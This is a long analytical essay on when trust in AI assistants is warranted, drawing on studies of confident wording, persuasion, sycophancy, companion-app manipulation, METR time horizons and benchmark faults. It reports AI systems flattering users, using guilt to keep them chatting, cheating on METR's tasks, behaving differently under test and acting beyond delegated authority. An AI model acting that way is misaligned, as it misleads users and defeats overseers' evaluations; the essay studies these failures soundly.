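Trust may respond to a change in an assistant only after a delay. If a traveller checks her assistant's fares once a month, an experimenter who makes the assistant worse and returns after a week will find her trust unchanged and may wrongly call it unwarranted. The delay still matters, because she is exposed to the worse assistant until her next check. Measuring trust several times and reporting how long it takes to fall would be more informative than measuring it once.

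People may also rely on an expert. Suppose the traveller uses the assistant because a consumer organisation tests it every quarter and publishes the results. Her trust depends on the assistant's performance only through those tests. An experimenter who degrades her copy alone, where the organisation can't see the change, removes the connection between performance and published results that makes her trust warranted. A fair experiment would have to degrade the version the organisation examines and wait for its next report. Jacovi and colleagues point out that whether such an expert deserves trust is a question about trust between people.

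It is also difficult to change only a system's accuracy. A weaker language model may write more clumsily as well as make more mistakes, and users might react to the clumsiness, so the experimenter needs a version that is less accurate but sounds the same.

Jacovi and colleagues argue that experiments on trivial tasks measure neither trust nor trustworthiness, because trust requires risk. They examined the seven datasets in ERASER, a benchmark for research on explaining how language systems reach their answers. They judged that only two or three involved enough effort for the user, and enough harm from a mistake, for trust to be relevant.

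Finally, users may know that a system is poor and follow it anyway. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) describes a lie-detection experiment that can separate this from not knowing how accurate the system is. Participants tried to identify the real John or Jane Doe from transcripts, with advice from an AI system. Before their final guess, some of them were told the AI's accuracy, which for the weakest version was one set out of five. Comparing them with those who were not told shows how much reliance comes from this lack of knowledge. The distinction goes back at least to 1994. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, Bauhs and Cooke found that year that information about an expert system improved people's sense of its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

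### Confident wording and long explanations

Experiments on induced trust reverse the three-step test by holding the system's quality fixed, varying something else about it, and measuring whether trust changes.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how the wording of a language model's answers affects people's trust in them. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. For 179 of them, the researchers varied whether the explanation said the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and used three different lengths. Participants gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

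Longer explanations persuaded participants but did not help them recognise errors. The researchers measured this by the chance that a participant would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.54 for long explanations, which for GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words, and 0.57 for answers of about nine words that gave no reasons. The statistical evidence favoured no difference between the two.

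The models' internal probabilities were a better guide to their errors than their explanations were. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, the probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6.

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time, although it was right only about half the time. This implies an over-reliance rate above 60 per cent. In every 100 decisions, even if participants accepted all of the roughly 50 right answers, they must also have accepted about 32 of the roughly 50 wrong ones. Some may have reached the same wrong answer on their own, so the model did not necessarily mislead them every time.

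Steyvers and colleagues also chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, which probably made them harder than the questions people usually ask, so participants who expected better performance may have been generalising sensibly from experience. The models are also old, and current ones would get more of these questions right. The result about length is likely to hold for longer, because it concerns how people read.

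Confident wording can be informative. In the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants became better at judging which answers were right. Their own answers did not improve, presumably because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. So "I am sure" can be good evidence, but only from a system that uses the phrase less often when it is likely to be wrong.

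Technical training doesn't fully protect people from misleading explanations. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists with some mathematical understanding of the models developed unwarranted trust in them.

### Persuasion by quantity

An AI system can also produce claims faster than anyone can check them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and had prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved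 opinion 8.3 points more than a conversation on a neutral topic did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from saying more. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. This limit also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75 per cent.

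Participants were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. If their belief in a persuader's honesty had depended on its accuracy, the correlation should have been much higher. However, the researchers did not vary accuracy experimentally, so this is not a proper test of whether trust was warranted. Being persuaded is also different from trusting someone, since an argument can convince a listener who has no opinion of the speaker.

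The effects extended to behaviour but faded. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation, and AI raised an average of 14.7 pence more per person than professional canvassers did. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect on a new decision to donate. Among people who rated the political positions again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single conversation therefore has limited lasting influence, but we can't infer from this what happens when someone consults the same system every day.

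### Flattery

Researchers call a language model sycophantic when it agrees with its users, praises them or approves of their conduct too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Other users had decided that all of these posters were at fault. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases.

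The researchers then tested how such approval affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the crowd that they were wrong. In another, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants who received approval reported 6 to 8 per cent more trust in the AI's performance and 6 to 9 per cent more in its morality. They were also 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

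The AI's approval reduced people's willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict by about 10 per cent in the live conversations and 28 per cent in the imagined disputes. The trust questions in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint suggest how flattery can distort someone's view of a system. The performance score combined ratings of how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous the AI was, but being told that you behaved well is not evidence that the AI is meticulous.

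The live conversations exaggerate the contrast, however. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference in trust may reflect dislike of the harsh chatbot. They had no neutral group because participants often took neutral replies for approval. The imagined disputes are better evidence about whether trust was warranted, because the crowd's verdict gave an independent standard and participants still put more trust in the reply that contradicted it.

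Flattery of this kind reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the new version praised almost anything they said, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. This fits the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, where participants also rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, so training a model on such ratings rewards flattery.

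The withdrawal suggests that users notice blatant flattery but are less likely to object to milder flattery. According to the preprint, Cheng and colleagues took the approving replies in the imagined disputes from a version of GPT-4o released in November 2024, months before the update. That version already excused people whom the crowd found at fault, and it caused no comparable outcry.

### Human-like manner

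The evidence is mixed on whether a friendly, human-like style induces trust. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier studies in which people found human-like agents more trustworthy, told them more and complied with them more readily. But when Cheng and colleagues gave half of the 804 participants replies in the tone of a close friend, the tone had no significant effect on their judgement of the dispute or their trust in the AI's performance. It affected only moral trust, where the friendly tone and flattery together produced less trust than their separate effects would predict.

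Culture may explain some of the disagreement. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that human-like design made people see a system as more human, but its effects on trust and engagement varied around the world. The researchers measured trust partly with a game played for money, in which each participant received 100 points and could send some to an AI. The experimenters tripled the points sent, and the AI chose how many to return. Participants gained from sending points only if the AI returned more than a third of what it received.

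The game has the advantage of measuring what people do, not only what they say. But participants knew that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, and in a single-round game such an AI would gain nothing by returning any. The number of points sent shows how much people trusted the AI, but a larger number does not show that their trust was better founded.

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, go furthest in imitating people. De Freitas and colleagues studied how six of them respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, chat briefly and then say goodbye, 1,200 times in all. In 37 per cent of cases the app used emotional tactics to prolong the conversation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something she would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by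 up to 14 times.

The analysis suggested that people stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The same tactics also made participants feel more manipulated and more inclined to give up the app. De Freitas and colleagues measured engagement, not trust, but their results are a reason not to treat long sessions as a sign that users trust a product, since some users may be staying to argue with it.

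### Memory and personalisation

It is harder to decide whether memory induces trust or earns it, because remembering a user can make a system better. An assistant that remembers that the traveller needs a step-free room will choose better hotels, and any trust she gains for that reason is warranted. Asking after her daughter by name may make her feel just as well understood, but it will not help the assistant choose hotels.

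The experiments on flattery and persuasion don't show how much the feeling of being known leads people to trust a system, because the participants had no history with the systems they used. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective. A direct test could give one group an assistant that uses what it remembers about them and another group an assistant that only mentions it. If both groups accepted equally bad advice at the same high rate, the feeling of being known would be a likely cause.

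### A cue that made little difference

Some plausible influences on trust are weak. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) asked 280 Italian participants to read one of three texts: the story of AI's development, a description of its technical abilities, or a recipe for tiramisu. Participants then rated imaginary AI systems in six situations on scales from 1 to 7.

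Neither the history of AI nor the technical description raised trust significantly above the level among participants who read a tiramisu recipe. Average willingness to follow the systems' output also did not differ significantly, at 4.25 after the history, 4.51 after the technical description and 4.30 after the recipe. The system's use mattered more than the text, with people trusting AI most for insurance, less for medicine and least for personal relationships.

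With 280 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The texts also described AI in general, not the systems that participants later rated. Guidi and colleagues cite earlier work by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, who found that telling users about an AI's inner motives changed how trustworthy they thought it was. Claiming that a particular assistant cares about its user may therefore affect trust even if a general description of AI does not.

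### Why surveys of public trust do not measure warrant

Surveys that ask the public how much they trust AI carry out only the first step of the three-step test. They can measure how high trust is and whether it has risen since last year, but not whether it would change if the systems got worse. If trust rises by five points in a year, people may have noticed that the systems improved, or the systems may have become better at pleasing them.

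General questions also don't specify what people are trusting AI to do. Two people who give opposite answers may be thinking of different uses, such as a translation app and facial recognition. The differences that Guidi and colleagues found between insurance, medicine and relationships suggest that an average over all uses is a poor guide to trust in any one of them.

The answers partly reflect things unrelated to a system's performance. The systems in Guidi and colleagues' experiment were imaginary, so participants had no performance to judge, but those with a better opinion of AI in general trusted them more. People's opinions of one another may matter too. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) asked 55 Colombian students to choose a guide for 30 situations, from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge. The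 students chose an adult 35 per cent of the time and an AI system 28 per cent of the time. Those with less trust in adults, peers and priests were more likely to choose AI. The study was small and exploratory, but if the pattern holds more widely, a scandal among doctors could raise trust in medical AI even if the AI hadn't changed.

A third experiment by Cheng and colleagues adds to the evidence that people's stated trust in AI is a poor guide to how much it influences them. All 801 participants received replies written by AI, but some were told that a person had written them. Participants who believed the reply came from AI reported trusting it less, and would have appeared sceptical in a survey, but the approving replies affected their judgement of the dispute just as much.

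Better questionnaires can solve only part of the problem. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) validated trust questionnaires using videos of AI systems that behaved either well or badly. In one, a chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. A questionnaire should detect the difference between this chatbot and one that answers correctly, but most errors that real users face are much harder to notice. A survey would come closer to measuring whether trust is warranted if it asked users how much they trust one named system with one task, before and after a known change in how well the system performs it.

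## Competence at a stated task

A claim of competence, like a claim of trustworthiness, has to specify a task and a context, but it also has to specify a success rate. An AI system that books the right flight 98 times in 100 may be good enough for someone taking a weekend trip but not for a courier carrying a donated kidney.

In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as telecommunications, defence and banking. The practitioners broadly agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does so consistently, and does nothing else. Testers can easily overlook the last requirement. For example, if they check only that an assistant booked the right flight, they will miss that it also added insurance nobody asked for.

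The practitioners differed widely on how often a system may fail. An architect of driver-assistance software aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours, and thinks his industry lacks the methods to show it has met that target. A defence architect accepts a wrong first answer as long as the system reaches a good one fast enough.

### Seeing that the reasoning is sound

Jacovi and colleagues describe two routes to warranted trust. The first requires the user to see that the system's actual reasoning is sound. For instance, a user who knows that the number of commas in a text should not affect the answer may distrust a system that counts them. Simplicity alone is not enough, because a layperson can follow a small decision tree for a specialised medical task without knowing what a good one would look like.

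Trusting a claim doesn't always require understanding every step behind it. A patient can trust a doctor who cites respectable studies without being able to follow them, as long as the patient knows that the studies are respectable and support the doctor's claims.

Checking the explanation from an assistant built on a language model justifies less trust than it may seem to. Suppose the assistant writes that the Lisbon meeting starts at two, that the airport is 40 minutes away, and that it therefore rejected a flight landing at half past one. The traveller can check this against her calendar and a map, but that tests only the answer, because nothing guarantees that the explanation describes how the assistant reached it. The check is still worth making, though it supports only this booking and is little evidence about the next one.

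People also tend to use assistants for tasks in which they lack expertise. Manzini and colleagues worry most about high-risk tasks, such as managing one's finances, where users may be unable to challenge the assistant's recommendations. For most tasks, most users have to base their trust on the assistant's results.

### Seeing good results

The second route is what Jacovi and colleagues call "trust in the evaluation scheme". This trust is warranted if only a system able to keep its contract could pass the evaluation. Evidence can come from experts who examine the system, records of its use, or test sets (collections of problems with known answers). Records of use are realistic, but nobody controls which cases they include. Testers can design a test set around a particular contract, for example by comparing a model's accuracy for people of different races, but its cases may not resemble those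 the system will meet.

Either kind of data supports a claim only if it represents the cases the claim is about and the recorded answers are correct. The data must also be recent enough that conditions haven't changed much since. Last year's bookings, for instance, are poor evidence if airlines have since rewritten their baggage rules. Finally, the measure must match the contract. A test that counts issued tickets doesn't show that travellers reach their meetings on time and within budget. Some contracts have no single adequate measure. Fairness, for example, has several formal definitions, each capturing a different aspect of it, and no system can satisfy them all.

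A widely used evaluation can violate these assumptions for some time before anyone notices. AI developers compared their models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems with automatic tests that check whether each solution works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems.

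These two faults push scores in opposite directions. The faulty tests affect at least 82 problems, about 16 per cent of the set, and can lower the score of a model that solves them correctly. A model that remembers a problem from training may score higher than it would on new work. Since the size of the second effect probably differs between models, no simple correction would make their scores comparable. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Anyone who had chosen a coding tool for its score could no longer treat that score as evidence that the tool was better at programming.

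A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which is a question about its aims as much as its ability.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

A system can pass a short test by luck, even if the test is representative, so a clean record only supports an upper bound on the failure rate. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

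Three hundred trials without a failure support the claim that the system fails at most 1 per cent of the time. One failure among them raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and the tester would then need roughly 470 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

Personal experience is weaker evidence of reliability than people might expect. A traveller whose assistant has made 20 bookings without a mistake can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 14 per cent. Her trust may be warranted in the sense that it would fall if the assistant got worse, but she can't tell from her evidence whether the assistant is excellent or gets one booking in ten wrong.

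Showing that a driver-assistance system meets the target of one failure in 100 million hours would take about 300 million hours of driving without a failure, or 34,000 years for one car that never stops. Even a large fleet would struggle to log that many hours before the next software release. Engineers therefore need other evidence for very low failure rates, such as analysis of the design or independent safeguards that would all have to fail at the same time.

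The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred bookings of the same route on the same airline are closer to one trial repeated than to 300 independent trials, and a system could complete all of them correctly but fail on every other airline.

### Tasks with many steps

A travel assistant takes many steps to plan a trip, including searching, comparing options, filling in forms and making payments. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of finishing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

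| Success rate per step | 10 steps without error | 100 steps without error | 1,000 steps without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To complete 100 steps without an error 99 times in 100, the assistant has to get each step right 99.99 per cent of the time. Showing this would take about 30,000 error-free trials of single steps, or 300 error-free trips, which contain the same number of steps. Whole trips are the better test because they also reveal errors in how the steps fit together. When METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) appeared, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing any single one.

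The calculation usually underestimates success because real errors are rarely independent. If an assistant's mistakes cluster on a few difficult trips, more of the other trips will be free of them. The assistant may also notice and correct its mistakes. One that errs on 1 per cent of steps but catches and repairs nine errors in ten would complete about 90 per cent of 100-step trips without a lasting error. But some mistakes can't be repaired, such as paying for a non-refundable ticket on the wrong date, so the success rate at the payment step matters far more than the rate at the search step.

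### How the required success rate changes the answer

Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, show how much a model's competence depends on the success rate required. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a "time horizon". METR pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the length of task at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures how hard a task is, not how long the model can work unattended.

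In May 2026 METR estimated the 50 per cent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and could not be more precise because its tasks do not give reliable measurements above that length. At 80 per cent success the horizon was about four hours, according to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 therefore limits the model to tasks at most a quarter as long. A person giving a model their payment card would want a success rate much higher than 80 per cent.

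METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, but their current length can't be inferred from their growth rate.

An agent with a 50 per cent success rate may still succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could identify the tasks in the first group could depend on the agent for that part of her work.

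METR's time horizons for individual models are less certain than the trend across models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human completion times, if it were as large as the variation between people, would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) reported in January that its estimates for 14 models changed when it revised its set of tasks, though they generally stayed within the earlier margins of error. People forecasting AI progress mostly care about the trend, but someone deciding whether to hand over a task today needs the horizon of a particular model.

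The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than those taking 30. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

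### What counts as success

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, but failed because the result depended on what it counted as success. METR (2026) reports that it detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). METR calculated the 50 per cent horizon in three ways (R&D World).

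| How METR treated cheating | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the range is so wide.

The first rule comes closest to what most customers are paying for, since they want working software and not a program that only fools the test. The 11.3-hour figure could still be too high or too low. METR may have missed some cheating and counted it as success, or the model may have cheated on tasks that it could have completed honestly. The third figure measures how well the model gets past METR's scoring, and few users need that.

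### Test tasks and ordinary work

Newer measurements suggest that competence on automatically scored tasks carries over only partly to other work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve quickly on tasks where a program can check the answer. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

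OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' work vary just as much. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's coding agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models, so an average of the two would not show how well they do either job.

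The increase since March does not measure improvement in the agents alone. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models got better. The success rate would rise with no change in the software if researchers learned not to delegate hopeless tasks, and it would understate progress if they began delegating more ambitious ones. Any success rate from actual use has this problem, because it depends on both the system and the tasks people choose to give it.

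Naam uses company data of this kind to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He estimates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, AI can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates for current models extrapolated from METR's measurements are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

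Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam reports that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten would still leave the estimates three or four times too long. This seems a good reason not to use METR's horizons to predict how an assistant will do in a particular office. It is a weaker reason to call the measurements wrong, since METR warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their output as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

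### What an update does to earlier evidence

All of this evidence is about one version of a system, and versions are soon replaced. METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol in late June 2026, and by late November OpenAI had released Sol 6.2, as Zvi mentions in *AI #196*.

Strictly, an update resets the count of clean trials to zero. If a provider showed a failure rate below 1 per cent with 300 clean trials and then replaced the model, those trials are evidence about the new model only if there is reason to think the two behave alike. A provider that updated its assistant every month would need 3,600 clean trials a year to keep making the same claim from testing alone.

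Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes that a changed system is still the same one if it performs the same technical function, has to meet the same criteria of trustworthiness, and meets them to a compatible degree. On this view, a retrained model can remain the same system even though its internal make-up has changed. The proposal captures what users care about, but someone still has to test the updated system to find out whether it is the same one.

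Testers can combine old evidence with new by stating why the old evidence should still apply to an updated model, then running a smaller test that could show otherwise. METR had found that GPT-5 and modest further development of similar models were unlikely to pose certain serious risks. When OpenAI released an updated model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extended this conclusion to it on the grounds that nothing critical to those risks had changed in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it was able to act on. METR also measured the new model's time horizon and found it in line with the existing trend. METR's conclusion was about what a model could not do, but the same method would work for a claim of competence.

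Giving a system more autonomy can undermine earlier evidence of its competence as much as changing its software does. A consultant told Bosch and colleagues about engineers who extended the autonomy of a 5-million-dollar underwater vehicle without first repeating the controlled tests. In a later trial, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. Similarly, a travel assistant's excellent record of suggesting flights doesn't show that it can reliably pay for them.

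Updates can also make people underestimate a system. Manzini and colleagues point out that someone used to an older version may not realise that the assistant can now make payments or phone calls for her.

### Whether a system can say when it is unsure

An aviation development lead described to Bosch and colleagues what they call the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which most of a system's answers are right but nobody can tell which are wrong. A system that flagged its doubtful answers well would largely solve this problem. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 bookings right and marks 30 as doubtful, including 18 of the 20 bad ones. If the traveller checks those 30, 68 of the 70 unchecked bookings are right, or 97 per cent. If the assistant marked 30 at random, she would catch only about six bad bookings, and about 80 per cent of the unchecked ones would be right, the same rate as without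 any marking.

A system's stated confidence should help identify its errors as well as be right on average. If an assistant got 80 per cent of bookings right and said it was "80 per cent sure" about every one, it would describe its overall accuracy correctly but give no indication of which bookings were wrong.

The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested had useful information about their own errors that their wording did not convey. Those models are now old, so the finding does not establish whether current models have the same gap.

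More recent evidence is indirect. It includes METR's findings on philosophical arguments and evaluation design, and an iXBT report that OpenAI's researchers still consider AI worse than themselves at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. A system that judges such work poorly is probably not a good judge of its own. The way developers score models may also make models less likely to express doubt. If a test gives no points for "I don't know" and takes none away for a wrong answer, a model scores best by always guessing.

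A model's own confidence matters less when something outside the model can check its answers. A defence architect whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed is content to let agents try 100 times until a result falls within the margin of error. But the gain depends on how reliable the check is. If a system is right 80 per cent of the time and a perfect check rejects every wrong answer, three independent attempts will produce a right answer 99 per cent of the time. If the check lets through half of the wrong answers, only 89 per cent of the accepted answers will be right, however many attempts the system makes. Another interviewee wants separate AI systems to write the code and its safeguards, for the same reason that programmers should not be the only testers of their own work.

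### Assistants with no single task

These requirements seem not to apply to a general assistant, because it has no single task to state. Its appeal is that users can ask for things nobody listed in advance. Manzini and colleagues add that developers can hardly imagine all the ways people will use an assistant until many of them have it. If competence can be claimed only for a stated task, it might seem that nobody can claim it for a general assistant.

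Success at one task is weaker evidence of other abilities in an AI system than in a human professional. Human abilities tend to go together, so we trust professionals broadly after seeing only a sample of their work. A good secretary who has never booked a ferry can probably book one. AI abilities are much less even. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that they vary greatly between types of task, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A score for general ability would not solve this problem. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, like the degrees on a thermometer. Even a measure with such units would not show whether an AI assistant can book a ferry.

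An open-ended product still performs particular tasks. An underwater-vehicle consultant's customers wanted an operator to press a button and have the vehicle carry out its mission. He told Bosch and colleagues that engineers had to break this vision into about 250 parts and take each one seriously. The provider of a travel assistant could publish separate success rates for searching fares, reading calendars, making payments and handling cancellations. It would also have to test complete trips. If 250 parts each worked 99.9 per cent of the time and failed independently, all of them would work together only 78 per cent of the time.

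The provider could also draw a random sample of real requests and report how often the assistant fulfilled them. This would give an open-ended assistant a success rate, but common requests would dominate it. An assistant could fulfil 95 per cent of requests and still fail every traveller who needs a wheelchair, if those travellers make fewer than one request in 20. The provider would have to report their results separately.

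Some requests will still fall outside what the provider has tested. The assistant may handle them well. A traveller risks little by asking it to suggest a walking route in a town it has never encountered, if she checks the map before setting out. She has much less reason to let it pay for a charter boat there without checking the booking first.

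## Alignment with the user's interests

A travel assistant that can reliably find the cheapest suitable fare can probably also find the fare that pays its provider the highest commission. Its success rate doesn't show which fare it will look for. This hardly matters with a calculator, because the user chooses every operation, but a traveller who gives the assistant her calendar and payment card leaves many choices to it. If it makes those choices in someone else's favour, she will be worse off the more competent it is.

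### Competence and alignment, in assistant and developer

Manzini and colleagues argue that an assistant deserves a user's trust if it can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with her values and interests. This requires a developer that can build those capabilities and has the competence, motives and commitments to align the assistant with its users.

Trust is a mistake if any of the four conditions is missing. A well-meaning start-up may not know how to keep an assistant aligned with its users' goals, while a highly skilled company may prefer to serve advertisers. People may also wrongly assume that a developer can assure them its product is safe. Manzini and colleagues think researchers often neglect this error.

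Manzini and colleagues' idea of alignment combines two qualities from a psychological model of trust. Integrity means keeping to principles that the user accepts, and benevolence means having intentions that fit the user's. Since Manzini and colleagues accept that AI systems have no motives, they think only an assistant's developers can literally betray its users.

A company's motives help to predict how it will treat users when its incentives change. A travel provider that cares only about profit might treat travellers well for years because satisfied customers return, then favour a hotel chain that offers it more than those customers are worth. An enforceable commitment might protect travellers just as well, whatever the provider's motives.

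A user may believe that an assistant is aligned with her interests because of its role as well as its manner. If she asks it for medical advice, she may expect it to be as committed to her health as a doctor is professionally required to be. She may then disclose things she would otherwise keep private. Unfounded distrust is also harmful, and Manzini and colleagues worry that it would be concentrated among older people and communities that earlier technologies left worse off.

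Manzini and colleagues think good design also needs sound company practices and outside governance, because some behaviour appears only once many people use a product and because a developer's commercial aims put pressure on its own procedures.

### Accidental misalignment and products that serve someone else

An assistant can fail its user either by departing from its developer's intentions or by following them. Manzini and colleagues illustrate the first with a medical assistant trained on posts from a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss health. It would give persuasive but unsafe advice that the developer did not want. Their example of paid-for hotel bookings illustrates the second, because the assistant works as designed.

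Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) explains that OpenAI measures alignment by whether its systems behave as their makers intend. An assistant that steered travellers towards one hotel chain on its provider's instructions could pass every test of alignment in this sense. Research by AI companies mostly looks for accidental misalignment, so good results do not show whether a product serves its provider at the user's expense.

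Some cases fall in between, such as the excessive flattery that OpenAI trained into ChatGPT in April 2025 without setting out to.

Alignment with the user is too broad to test as a single property. It can be divided into four narrower requirements:

- The assistant stays within the scope that the user authorised.
- It reports honestly on its own work.
- It behaves the same way whether or not anyone is observing it.
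- It follows a stated order of priority when the interests of the user, the provider and third parties conflict.

This list draws on several sources. An assistant could meet all four requirements and still serve someone badly, for instance by misjudging what sort of hotel she likes, but an outsider could hope to detect failures of these kinds.

### Staying within the authorised scope

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) treats the use of an AI agent as delegation, in which the user authorises the agent to act for her within defined limits. An agent can exceed those limits without causing harm, for example by moving a meeting without permission to a time that happens to suit everyone. A test that checks only for harmful outcomes would count this as safe, but the user would still have reason to object because she had not authorised the change.

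SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents acted outside the authority they had been given in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. The runs covered 24 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. They took place in a simulated environment built to examine authorisation, so the figure is not an estimate of how often agents exceed their authority on ordinary errands. The researchers suggest that current safety training may teach agents to avoid harmful outcomes more than to respect the limits of what users have authorised.

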